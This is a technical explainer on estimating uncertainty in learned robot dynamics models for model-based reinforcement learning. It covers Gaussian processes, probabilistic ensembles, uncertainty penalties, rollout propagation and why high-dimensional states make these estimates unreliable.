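# Uncertainty estimation in high-dimensional learned dynamics models, and why it remains unstable

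## What does it mean for a dynamics model to know how wrong it may be?

A learned dynamics model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts what happens next when an agent acts. It learns from records of a situation, the action taken in it, and the situation just afterwards. Robotics researchers like such models because a trial inside one uses very few resources and cannot damage a machine. But no learned model is exactly right, and its errors are usually larger in some situations than in others. An agent that plans or explores with one therefore needs an estimate of how large the error in each prediction is likely to be. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to provide that estimate, and a model "knows how wrong it may be" when the estimate is good.

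### From one step to a rollout

A four-legged robot walking across a floor might record its *state* fifty times a second, as a list of physical quantities such as joint angles and velocities. Engineers call this state proprioceptive because it describes the robot's own body. The *action* is a list of commands to the joints. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, for instance by how closely the robot matches the speed its operator requested. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

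The dynamics model is a function f that maps the present state and action to a predicted next state:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) calls this a forward model and describes it as by far the most common type. Many versions also predict the reward. A model that works from images or other rich observations is usually called a *world model*. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions.

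A forecast that reaches one fiftieth of a second ahead is little use for planning, so the model predicts further by taking each prediction as its next input. This chain of predictions is called a *rollout*, and its number of steps is the *horizon*. After the first input, which is a real state, every input already contains some error, and the model adds more at each step.

How fast the total error grows depends on how each step changes the error carried over from earlier steps. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.05 and adds a new error of 0.01. After ten steps the total is about 0.13. After a hundred steps, or two seconds of walking, it is about 26. If each step instead shrank the existing error by a tenth, the total would never pass 0.1. Real systems can amplify error in some directions of the state and shrink it in others, which is one reason why accuracy at one step is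 a poor predictor of accuracy at a hundred.

A planner can use rollouts to compare many candidate action sequences, carry out the start of the best one, and plan again. A policy can also train on rollouts, using the model as a simulator. Both methods search for high predicted reward, so they also find places where the model predicts high reward by mistake. Researchers call this *model exploitation*, and it is the main reason an agent that acts on a model needs some warning of where the model may be wrong.

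The size of the state varies widely between systems. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner long used as a benchmark, has a state of 17 numbers. In recorded data from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, the state has 45 numbers and the action has 12 (Singh, 2026, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*). The world model DINO-WM (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *DINO-WM*) predicts visual features, the numbers that a ready-made image network computes for each small patch of a picture, rather than joint angles or pixels. The version tested in *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) represents one frame as 256 patches of 384 numbers each, or 98,304 numbers. (Zhou and colleagues give 14 × 14 patches, which makes 75,264.) Yet in one of the tasks, where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block about a flat surface, five numbers are enough to describe the scene: two for the pusher's position, two for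 the block's position, and one for the block's angle.

### Why a prediction goes wrong

Suppose the walking robot steps on a damp patch. Its foot sometimes slips and sometimes grips, even when the sensors record the same state and the robot takes the same action. Uncertainty that comes from this randomness is *aleatoric*. More data will not remove it, because a model can learn that both outcomes occur but not which one comes next. Moerland and colleagues point out that a plain network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the possible next states, which here would be a half-slip that never happens.

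Now suppose the robot has only walked on flat ground and comes to a staircase. Its motion on the stairs may be quite predictable, but the model has no data about it. Uncertainty due to missing data is called *epistemic* uncertainty, and recordings of stair-climbing would reduce it.

A model can also be wrong for reasons other than chance or missing data. The network may be too small, or of the wrong form, to represent how a foot sticks and releases, and then no amount of data would remove the error. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, call this *model inadequacy*, meaning that the model class does not contain the function that generated the data, so only a more capable model will help. They distinguish it from aleatoric uncertainty and from parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about which parameter values are right when the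 data are finite. Most papers in this literature use "epistemic" to mean parameter uncertainty.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model's input as well as on the world. Khan and Šiljak give the example of friction. A single image of a floor looks the same whether or not the floor is slippery, so a model given one image cannot infer the friction, and the resulting variation is effectively noise. A model given several frames could in principle infer the friction from how objects move. Neither model could predict an unseen shove. The simulator may be deterministic in all three cases.

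These distinctions matter because the most common estimate of uncertainty responds to only one of the three sources. The method is to train several models for the same task, an ensemble, and to measure how far their predictions spread. A little algebra shows what that spread can contain. Let y be the true next state, f\* the average next state that perfect knowledge would predict, g the best approximation to f\* that the model class allows with unlimited data, and fᵢ the model that came out of training run i. Then the error of that model is

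y − fᵢ = (y − f\*) + (f\* − g) + (g − fᵢ)

The first bracket is chance, the next is model inadequacy, and the last is the shortfall of this particular training run. Only the last contains i, so the other two, however large, cancel in the difference between any two models. Part of the last bracket can also cancel, because the same gap in the data may push every model in the same direction, and the spread does not reflect that shared error. Singh therefore writes that the spread estimates "at most" the parameter uncertainty. Agreement among models is easy to mistake for evidence that they are right.

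Abbas and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). They trained networks on 5,000 points with x between −1 and 2. Because the points are dense and have no noise, almost any remaining error inside that range must come from the network. An ensemble of networks with three hidden layers fitted the curve well, and its spread widened outside the training range, as it should. Networks with a single hidden layer could not fit the curve everywhere, and the spread of their ensemble did not reliably show where they had failed. A network that also learned to output its own variance was much better at marking those errors, because training could most easily account for them by increasing the variance.

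The same study found that more training can make the problem worse. It used an ensemble of 20 networks, each with only four hidden units, on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. As learning went on, the correlation between the ensemble's variance and the true squared error weakened. The study's presumed explanation is that the networks converged on similar predictions, so their disagreement shrank while the errors remained.

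### The right size and the right order

An uncertainty estimate can be good in two respects, and success in one does not guarantee success in the other.

A model is *calibrated* when the uncertainty it outputs matches the errors it makes. If the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the model outputs the correct standard deviation σ, 68% of errors fall within one σ and 95% within two. *Coverage* is the share of errors that actually fall within a given number of σ. Singh measures it across all trajectories, steps and state dimensions.

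*Ranking* is the ability to order predictions from probably right to probably wrong. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is the correlation between the ranks of the uncertainties and the ranks of the errors. A score of +1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they have no consistent relation, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Because the score uses only ranks, multiplying every uncertainty by ten doesn't change it.

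Suppose a model underestimates its errors, predicting a standard deviation of 1 when they are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. Its one-sigma interval then contains 38% of the errors instead of 68%, because it extends half a true standard deviation on either side of the prediction. Its two-sigma interval contains 68% instead of 95%.

Let the same factor of two hold everywhere. Where the true standard deviation is 0.2 the model outputs 0.1, and where it is 6 the model outputs 3. Coverage is 38% throughout, yet the order of the situations, from safest to most dangerous, is exactly right. (Spearman's correlation with individual errors would still fall short of +1, even for a perfect estimate, because a draw from a wide distribution is sometimes small by luck.)

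The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 in half of all situations and 3 in the other half, but the model always outputs 1.76. Its interval then covers 92% of the errors in the easy half and 44% in the hard half. The overall coverage is 68%, which looks like perfect calibration, although the estimate contains no information about which half the robot is in. Coverage averaged over a whole dataset should therefore be reported with a ranking score.

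The first of these failures occurs in practice. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) concludes that the uncertainty from the model of the ANYmal D robot is safe to use for ranking predictions but misleading as a measure of how far they are from the truth.

### What the estimate is for

Whether it matters that an uncertainty estimate is too large or too small depends on how the agent uses it. Khan and Šiljak list the main uses in the literature, and in most of them the agent penalises uncertainty, stops because of it, or seeks it out.

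Penalising is the most demanding use of an uncertainty estimate, because the size of the estimate matters as well as its ranking. MOPO is a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. It trains the policy on r − λu, where r is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty, and the *penalty weight* λ sets how much reward to subtract per unit of uncertainty. Suppose that action A has a predicted reward of 10 and a correct uncertainty of 4, and action B has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 1. With λ = 1, the scores are 6 and 7, so the policy prefers B. Halving both uncertainties changes the scores to 8 and 7.5, so the policy prefers A, although the ranking of the uncertainties is unchanged.

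Doubling λ would correct this, and Singh notes that the penalty weight can compensate for any constant factor. However, no single λ can correct a factor that differs between one step and a hundred, or between parts of the state space.

Deciding when to stop a rollout requires less information from the uncertainty estimate. MOReL, another offline method, ends a rollout in a penalty state once the estimate is high enough to class the situation as unknown. A ranking is enough if the engineer sets the threshold by rank, for example at the most uncertain 5% of the training data. But a rule that stops the rollout once the predicted position of a foot may be off by more than two centimetres needs an uncertainty in centimetres.

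Exploration rewards uncertainty instead of penalising it. An agent that runs Plan2Explore steers towards states where the estimate is high, to collect data there. To choose the single most informative next state, it only needs to rank states by uncertainty. To choose among whole plans, it must add up the uncertainties along each one, so their relative sizes matter too, though multiplying them all by the same positive constant wouldn't change the choice. The uncertainty must also be epistemic, which can't be tested by checking coverage or how well the estimates rank errors. An agent that seeks out randomness will keep returning to the damp patch and learn nothing new from it.

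### What "unstable" means

This difficulty was already known in 2020, when Moerland and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning "can be unstable" if the agent has to learn its model, because such a model is uncertain and only approximate. They also listed the extra settings needed to estimate uncertainty as a drawback of the approach. In *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020) described the central challenge as learning high-dimensional transition functions from limited data in a way that "can account for model uncertainty", and they called for more research on networks that do so. Six years later, Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent problems.

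An uncertainty estimate should be called unstable when no fixed correction would make it accurate. A fuel gauge that always shows half the true level is badly calibrated but stable, because a driver who knows about the error can double the reading. An estimate can become unstable in three ways.

- **The estimate changes with the settings.** An engineer who trains seven models instead of three, or trains them for longer, may get a different uncertainty for the same state and action, even if the prediction is no better or worse. A penalty weight that suited the old numbers may not suit the new ones.
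- **Its relation to the error changes with the horizon and the data.** A standard deviation that is right at one step can be far too small at fifty, where the inputs are the model's own predictions. The relation can also break when a policy improves and takes the robot into states that the training data did not contain. Such a difference between training and use is a *distribution shift*.
- **It can fail differently from one model or seed to the next.** A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ in nothing else can produce one estimate that ranks errors well and another that does not. An average over many runs conceals this, and a robot has to act on the model it was given.

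## How is the uncertainty computed?

Before neural networks became dominant, many robot learning systems used Gaussian processes, which compute an error bar with every prediction but work poorly when the state has many dimensions. Neural networks work better on such states but don't produce error bars on their own, so researchers construct them, usually by training several networks and comparing their predictions.

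### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before it has any data, it allows every function of a certain smoothness. Each observation makes the functions that miss it improbable. The uncertainty at a new input is the spread of the remaining functions there. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control), the best-known system built on this idea. PILCO trains a separate Gaussian process for each number in the state to predict how much that number will change in one step.

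A formula called the kernel sets how similar the outputs at two inputs x and x′ should be. PILCO uses the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−½ Σ_d (x_d − x′_d)² / ℓ_d²)

where x contains the state and the action, σ_f² is the variance of the function before any data arrive, and the length-scale ℓ_d sets how far one can move along dimension d before the similarity fades. Let K hold the kernel values between all pairs of the n training inputs, k\* the values between those inputs and a new one, y the observed changes, and σ_w² the variance of the noise. Then the prediction and its uncertainty are

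mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ y

variance = σ_f² − k\*ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k\*

With a single data point, σ_f² = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ_w² = 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at the point itself, 0.23 half a length-scale away, 0.64 one length-scale away, and almost 1 three length-scales away. This uncertainty is epistemic, since it grows with distance from the data. Adding σ_w² gives the variance of the next observation. *PIPPS* (2019), a later study of PILCO, separates the two parts in the same way, but warns that the learned noise need not equal the real observation noise.

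PILCO depends on these error bars. Deisenroth and colleagues tested it on the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart must swing up a hanging pole and balance it. The full system succeeded in 94.52% of cases, but it never succeeded when they discarded the model's uncertainty and kept only the mean predictions. Random early trials seldom bring the pole near upright, so the model has to extrapolate to get there. Without error bars, its long-range predictions were essentially arbitrary and gave the learning algorithm no useful direction for improvement.

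The computing time for PILCO's uncertainty calculation rises steeply with the size of the state. Each step takes time proportional to n²E²D, where n is the number of data points, E the number of outputs and D the number of inputs. The cart-pole has four state numbers and one action, while ANYmal D has 45 state numbers and 12 actions. By this formula, each step would take about 1,400 times as long for ANYmal D with the same amount of data. ANYmal D would also need more data. PILCO switched to an approximation after 300 data points, while the public ANYmal D recording has 10,000 rows, which Singh estimates is 0.13% of what the original model was meant to train on. The largest system in the PILCO article was a simulated unicycle with 12 state numbers.

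A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate is also reliable only if the kernel suits the robot. The squared-exponential kernel assumes smooth change, but the velocity of a foot changes almost instantly when it hits the floor. A short length-scale lets the model follow the jump, but then each observation informs predictions only very close to it, and the variance is large almost everywhere. A long length-scale smooths the jump away, and the resulting errors do not directly affect the variance, because y does not appear in its formula. Once the kernel's settings are fixed, the variance depends only on where the data lie. PILCO fits those settings to the data, but it uses one set for the whole state space.

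### The probabilistic ensemble

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) proposed PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the design that most later work starts from.

Each network in PETS has two outputs for every number in the state, a mean μ and a variance σ². Together they describe a Gaussian distribution over the next state. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the network gave a high probability to what actually happened. For one recorded step with true outcome y it is

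L = ½ Σⱼ [ (yⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ² + log σⱼ² + log 2π ]

where j runs over the numbers in the state. (PETS leaves out the ½ and the constant log 2π, which do not affect where the minimum lies.) The squared error appears divided by the variance, so a network can reduce its loss on a hard input by raising σ². The term log σ² charges it for doing so.

Suppose the error is 0.2, so its square is 0.04. The first two terms in the bracket add up to −2.2 when σ² = 0.04, −0.6 when σ² is four times smaller, and −1.6 when it is four times larger. Their sum is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, or the average squared error if the network is trained on many similar inputs. A variance that is too small raises the sum more than one that is too large by the same factor.

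The loss constrains the variance only at the training points. Chua and colleagues found that the variance could take any value elsewhere, and that it occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded, so they confined it to the range it had covered on the training data. This prevents extreme values, but a single network trained on flat ground then cannot output a larger variance on a staircase than the largest it gave on the training data.

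A small change to the loss can drive the predicted variance to zero. Singh found such a change in the code of RWM-U, the model of the ANYmal D robot. Instead of computing the likelihood, the code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian N(μ, σ²) and takes its squared distance from the true value y. On average that squared distance is (y − μ)² + σ², which is smallest when σ = 0, no matter how noisy the robot is.

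The variance output estimates randomness, and an ensemble is meant to estimate the uncertainty due to missing data. PETS trains five networks, each with different initial random weights and its own bootstrapped dataset, which is a sample of N steps drawn with replacement from the N recorded ones. Such a sample omits about 37% of the original steps and repeats others. The five networks should learn much the same function where data are plentiful, but they can disagree where data are missing. Later methods often drop the resampling. *MOReL* (2020) and *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) rely on different initial weights and a different order of the training data.

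If one picks a network at random and then draws a next state from its Gaussian, the variance of the result splits exactly into two parts. For N networks whose means average to μ̄,

total variance = (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The average of the members' variances is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means, called the disagreement, is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Although the equation is exact, these labels are approximate because σᵢ² can also contain model inadequacy, which then counts as randomness, as Abbas and colleagues' test curve showed.

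### Carrying uncertainty through a rollout

Everything so far applies to a single prediction step. At the second step, the input is itself uncertain, and there are several ways to propagate that uncertainty.

*Moment matching* replaces the model's predicted distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, and uses this as the next input. PILCO computes the mean and variance with exact formulas. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) credits moment matching with smoother gradients and fewer local optima than random sampling, which helps algorithms that improve a policy by following gradients. Another method approximates the Gaussian process as linear around its current input. It ran five to ten times faster in Deisenroth and colleagues' tests but produced variances that were too small. PILCO learned the cart-pole task in about 83% of runs with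 this approximation, compared with 95% with moment matching.

Moment matching works poorly when the possible trajectories split into separate groups, because it fits a single Gaussian to all of them. On the damp patch, that Gaussian would be centred on a half-slip that never happens. Deisenroth and colleagues saw such a split early in training on a double pendulum. PILCO resolved it by learning a policy that forced all the trajectories into one group.

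PETS instead uses *particles*, which start as 20 copies of the current state. It moves each particle forward by sampling from the Gaussian predicted by one of the networks in the ensemble, then repeats. The particles can split into any number of groups. Chua and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the network. TS∞ keeps the same network for a particle throughout the rollout, while TS1 picks a new one at random at every step.

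Whether each particle keeps one network or switches at every step can change the estimate by a large factor. Suppose that each network adds a small constant error to the position at every step, that these errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 across a large ensemble, and that nothing else is uncertain. After 100 steps, particles that keep their network have a spread of 100 × 0.01 = 1, while particles that switch have a spread of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 because their errors partly cancel. Keeping one network represents ignorance more faithfully, because the robot's real dynamics do not change from step to step, so a model with the wrong friction is wrong at every step. It also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The average variance among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the variance between the averages of those groups is epistemic.

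Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge that PILCO treats model uncertainty as fresh noise at each step, which can lead it to underestimate that uncertainty. They add that moment matching usually gives cautious estimates.

The simplest option is to feed forward only the average prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which introduced RWM-U, uses this method. At every step, all five members start from the same predicted state, and the model records how much their predictions for the next step differ. Singh points out that this stops the spread from accumulating. In the example with constant errors, the spread would be 0.01 at both the first step and the hundredth, while any error in the average prediction kept growing.

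Deterministic formulas are still used. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) passes the mean and variance of the predicted next state through the value function, the network that estimates future reward, so that the policy's training target also has a variance.

### What the PETS experiments showed

Chua and colleagues compared these choices on four simulated tasks: cart-pole, reaching and pushing with a robot arm whose state has 14 numbers, and HalfCheetah, whose state has 17. They combined four kinds of model with several kinds of propagation and used a planner to choose the actions.

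The kind of model mattered more than the kind of propagation. Ensembles of networks with variance outputs did best on every task except the cart-pole. Single networks with a variance output ranked second, ensembles without one third, and single networks without one last. More elaborate propagation helped only slightly. Moment matching was competitive on the low-dimensional tasks but unreliable on HalfCheetah. A Gaussian process with moment matching slightly beat PETS on the cart-pole but required too much computation to run on the other three tasks.

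These results supported the use of ensembles. On HalfCheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method that learns without a model. But the results date from 2018 and cover only states with at most 17 dimensions. The published learning curves also plot the best reward reached so far, averaged over ten runs. These curves can't fall, so they don't show when a run learned the task and later got worse at it.

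In the PETS ranking, a single network with a variance output did better than an ensemble without one, even though the standard versions of these simulated tasks have no randomness. If the variance marked places where the network fitted badly, as it did for Abbas and colleagues, then PETS succeeded partly because its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was really an estimate of model inadequacy. Modelling uncertainty also helped over long horizons. When the planner looked too far ahead on HalfCheetah, performance fell with a plain network but held up with particles. Once the particles have spread out, they score much the same whatever the later actions are, so the planner in effect ignores that part of the future.

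### Turning an ensemble into a penalty

PETS averages reward over its particles, so it doesn't need a single number for uncertainty. Methods that penalise uncertainty need such a number, and they differ in how they compute it from the same ensemble.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the largest variance that any member outputs:

u = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Σᵢ is the member's covariance matrix, which for PETS-style networks has the variances on its diagonal, and the bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They take the maximum rather than the average to be cautious. Although they derive the idea of a penalty from a bound on the policy's true return, they say that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave the choice of λ to the user. The definition is ambiguous because they call u a standard deviation, but the formula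 uses a covariance. *VIPO* (2025) still uses this estimate, with Σ as a covariance.

MOPO computes its penalty from the variances that its ensemble members predict, without comparing one member's prediction with another's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement, a common description that is wrong for MOPO itself. Five networks could predict five different futures, and the penalty would still be small if each predicted a small variance. The penalty rises where data is missing only if some member's variance happens to rise there, which the likelihood loss does nothing to ensure.

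*MOReL* trains an ensemble of four dynamics models and computes uncertainty as the largest distance between any two of their mean predictions, maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖. It then compares this distance with a threshold.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (2020), which introduced LOMPO, draws a next state from one randomly chosen ensemble member and computes that state's log-likelihood under every member. The penalty is the variance of those log-likelihoods, so it responds to differences in the members' variances as well as their means.

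*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* picks one member of the ensemble and measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its Gaussian and a single Gaussian fitted to all the others. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The method uses this score mainly to rank the predictions in each batch and discard the more uncertain ones. It also subtracts the score from the reward, with a weight of only 0.001.

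In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared all of these measures and found that they differ widely in how closely they follow the true error. They also added a simpler measure, the square root of the total variance given above.

The formulas can give very different values for the same predictions. For example, five ensemble members predict that a joint will move to 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5, each with a variance of 0.02. The mean of these predictions is 1.1 and their variance is 0.044, so the disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, is 0.21. Adding each member's variance gives a total variance of 0.02 + 0.044 = 0.064, or a standard deviation of 0.25. The largest gap between two members is 0.6. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the fifth prediction changed to 1.0, in line with the others.

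| Estimate | Fifth member predicts 1.5 | Fifth member predicts 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest member standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Disagreement (standard deviation of the means) | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Total ensemble standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Largest pairwise gap (MOReL) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence, fifth member picked | 5.0 | 0.012 |
| Log-likelihood variance (LOMPO), sampled state 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.015 |

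If the action earns a predicted reward of 1 and λ = 1, the penalised reward with the outlier present ranges from 0.86 to −5, depending on the formula, so one penalty weight cannot suit all six. Giving each formula its own λ, chosen so that all the penalties equal 0.25 in the middle column, would not help either. The penalties in the last column would then range from 0.25 for MOPO, whose penalty the outlier does not change, to less than 0.001 for the two estimates built on likelihoods. Those two also depend on chance. If the KL calculation had picked the second member instead of the fifth, the result with the outlier present would have been 0.29 instead of 5.0.

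The choice between variance and standard deviation also affects the size of the penalty. The RWM-U paper defines its penalty as the variance of the members' means, but its code computes the standard deviation. Singh reports that the first author confirmed the code as the intended version. In the example, the two differ by a factor of 5 with the outlier and 16 without it, so a penalty weight tuned for one will be wrong for the other, by an amount that varies between states.

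The uncertainty estimate can also depend on the number of dimensions in the state. If the same five predictions occurred in each of ANYmal D's 45 state dimensions, MOReL's gap would grow from 0.6 to 4.0, because a distance accumulates over dimensions. An estimate that averages over dimensions would not change. The exploration method Plan2Explore uses such an average. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) gives it as the variance across ensemble members in each dimension of the latent state, averaged over the dimensions.

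### Uncertainty from one network

Training and storing an ensemble of five networks takes roughly five times the compute and memory of a single network, and several methods are designed to avoid this. *Dropout* switches off random units in a network during training. If dropout stays on after training, repeated predictions for the same input differ, and their spread serves as the uncertainty estimate. *Variational* methods learn a mean and a standard deviation for every weight and sample whole networks from them. *Laplace* methods train one network normally and then fit a Gaussian around its weights, wide in the directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss.

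Each of these yields a collection of networks, so the formulas for an ensemble still apply. But these networks usually cluster around a single solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different ones. Lu and colleagues note that ensembles generally do better than variational methods. Chua and colleagues preferred ensembles as the simpler option because they saw nothing extra to tune, although the number of members still has to be chosen.

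### Ensembles that share most of their parts

For models that predict from images, the compute needed for a full ensemble is harder to justify. LOMPO instead shares one encoder, the network that turns an image into a latent state, and trains several small transition models that predict the next latent state from the current one. Sharing the encoder also makes the predictions comparable. Separately trained encoders could represent the same scene by quite different vectors, so the distance between their predictions would be meaningless. During training, LOMPO picks one transition model at random for each step, so that all of them learn to work in the same latent space with about as much compute as training a single model. Its rollouts also switch models at each step, like the TS1 particles in PETS.

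*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which uses one world model to produce the rollout and a separate set of small networks to estimate uncertainty. Each small network predicts the image features that the encoder will compute at the next step, and the disagreement among their predictions is the uncertainty. These networks add little computation, but the agent needs to know about the world model's errors, and the disagreement instead shows how hard the next features are to predict from the latent state. The world model's own prediction may be wrong even where all the networks agree.

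RWM-U, which models a proprioceptive state, also limits its ensemble to small output networks, called heads. A shared recurrent network, the trunk, encodes the last 32 observations and actions as a vector z. Each of the five heads uses z to predict a mean and a variance for the next observation, and training minimises the heads' average loss. The penalty uses only the spread of the five means. The code also computes the average of the heads' variances, but Singh found that policy training never uses it.

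Errors common to all ensemble members cancel when their disagreement is computed, so sharing components between members can hide errors. Separately trained members share their data and architecture. Members with one encoder also share whatever it leaves out of the latent state, and heads on one trunk share nearly everything. Singh cites four earlier studies showing that such heads disagree too little, and explains that they can disagree only about information the trunk carries. If the trunk maps the first step of a staircase to the same z as a stretch of flat floor, all five heads receive identical inputs in both places, so their spread is the same in both, and adding more heads would not change this.

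## Why is it harder in high dimensions?

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained ensembles on recordings of five simulated bodies and planned with them. On a cart-pole, a robotic finger, a ball in a cup and a two-legged walker, the planner earned almost as much reward as it did with the simulator. Every type of model failed on the fifth body, a humanoid, even though its dataset covered about five hours, compared with one hour for the cart-pole. The planner found actions that the learned model predicted would make the humanoid float in mid-air.

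The humanoid has the largest state of the five, but it also falls over easily and can touch the ground in many ways, so this experiment does not show that size was the cause. Several mechanisms could make uncertainty estimates poor when the state is large. Some can be proved with arithmetic, others have been measured in experiments, and the rest are arguments that nobody has yet tested on dynamics models.

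### One number for many coordinates

A reward penalty is a single number, so every formula that Lu and colleagues compared condenses the ensemble's predictions for the whole state into one value. This can hide a local warning. Suppose the members disagree by 1 in every coordinate of the state except one, perhaps a knee angle, where they disagree by 5. With D coordinates, the root-mean-square disagreement is

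√[(D − 1 + 5²) / D] = √(1 + 24/D)

The root-mean-square disagreement would be 1 without the knee's extra disagreement, which raises it by 84% when D is 10 but by only 1.2% when D is 1,000. A Euclidean distance such as MOReL's is √D times the root-mean-square, so it rises by the same percentages.

An engineer could set a more sensitive threshold, but sampling noise limits how sensitive it can be. If the five members' predictions are Gaussian, the estimated variance in one coordinate has a standard error of 0.71 times the true value. Averaging over D independent coordinates reduces this noise to 0.71/√D, but the knee's effect on the mean square shrinks faster, as 24/D. The effect is about eleven times the noise with 10 coordinates, about equal to it with 1,000, and a tenth of it with DINO-WM's 98,304.

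Taking the largest disagreement in any coordinate avoids this dilution, but the maximum rises by chance as the number of coordinates grows. If the true spread is 1 in every coordinate, the largest spread measured across five members is typically 1.75 with 45 independent coordinates and 2.2 with 1,000. A spread of 5 at the knee would usually still stand out, but a spread of 2 would not.

Averaging helps, however, when disagreement rises in every coordinate. If it doubles everywhere, the root-mean-square doubles whatever the value of D, and more coordinates make that doubling easier to tell from noise. A larger state therefore makes a summary number better at detecting widespread problems, although it becomes worse at detecting problems confined to a few coordinates.

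If a model is perfectly calibrated in each of D coordinates and its errors are independent, the probability that all D of its 95% intervals contain their true values at once is 0.95^D.

| State | Coordinates | Rise in root-mean-square from the knee | All 95% intervals hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 165% | 81% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 55% | 42% |
| ANYmal D | 45 | 24% | 10% |
| DINO-WM | 98,304 | 0.01% | practically never |

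For all 45 of ANYmal D's intervals to contain the true values at once 95% of the time, each would have to extend 3.25 standard deviations from the prediction instead of 1.96. Small errors in the predicted standard deviations also matter more in high dimensions. If they are 10% too small, coverage of the 1.96-standard-deviation intervals drops only from 95% to 92% in each coordinate, but joint coverage drops from 10% to under 3%.

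Singh measures coverage separately for each coordinate, so even a perfect score would not mean that the whole predicted state was usually inside its intervals. If the errors in the 45 coordinates were independent, 95% intervals would contain the whole state only about 10% of the time. Singh notes that the coordinates are not independent, and for Gaussian errors centred on zero, correlation can only raise that figure, up to 95% if all the errors rise and fall together. Coverage of the whole state matters only for some uses, such as enforcing a rule that no joint may pass its limit. A reward penalty does not require it.

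### Far from the data

Suppose recordings fill the inner 90% of the range of every input. The cart-pole's model has five inputs, so the recordings cover 0.9⁵ = 59% of the possible combinations. ANYmal D's model has 57 inputs, so recordings that fill 90% of each range cover only 0.9⁵⁷ = 0.25% of the combinations. Almost any combination chosen at random would lie outside the recorded range of at least one input, and the model would have to extrapolate.

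An ensemble should disagree when it extrapolates, but the training loss does nothing to make it do so. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves what happens in a simple case, a linear model with more weights than data points, trained by gradient descent on data without noise. Each data point constrains the weights in one direction. In the directions that the data do not touch, the weights keep their random starting values, so the variance of the members' predictions at an input x is

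α² ‖Px‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies in the untouched directions. Young trained ensembles of 256 members with 60 weights on 20 data points, and their variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

For an input x that points in a random direction, the untested part Px holds on average a fraction 1 − n/d of the squared length, where n is the number of data points and d is the number of weights. In Young's test, this fraction is two thirds. The fraction grows with d, so the same amount of data leaves more of each input untested in higher dimensions.

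The size of the disagreement also depends on α, which is a setting, but disagreement can still rank inputs correctly by uncertainty. If the true weights come from a Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is then wrong by the same factor, (α/τ)², at every input, so the ranking is correct and a penalty weight could correct the size. Young's conclusion that disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than the uncertainty is therefore too pessimistic about ranking.

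Weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every weight towards zero, can remove the disagreement between ensemble members that would otherwise signal missing data. In the linear model it leaves only one solution, so members trained on the same data converge to identical predictions everywhere, including where there are no data. Giving each member a different sample of the data does not help in directions missing from every sample, because every member predicts zero for an input that lies entirely in those directions.

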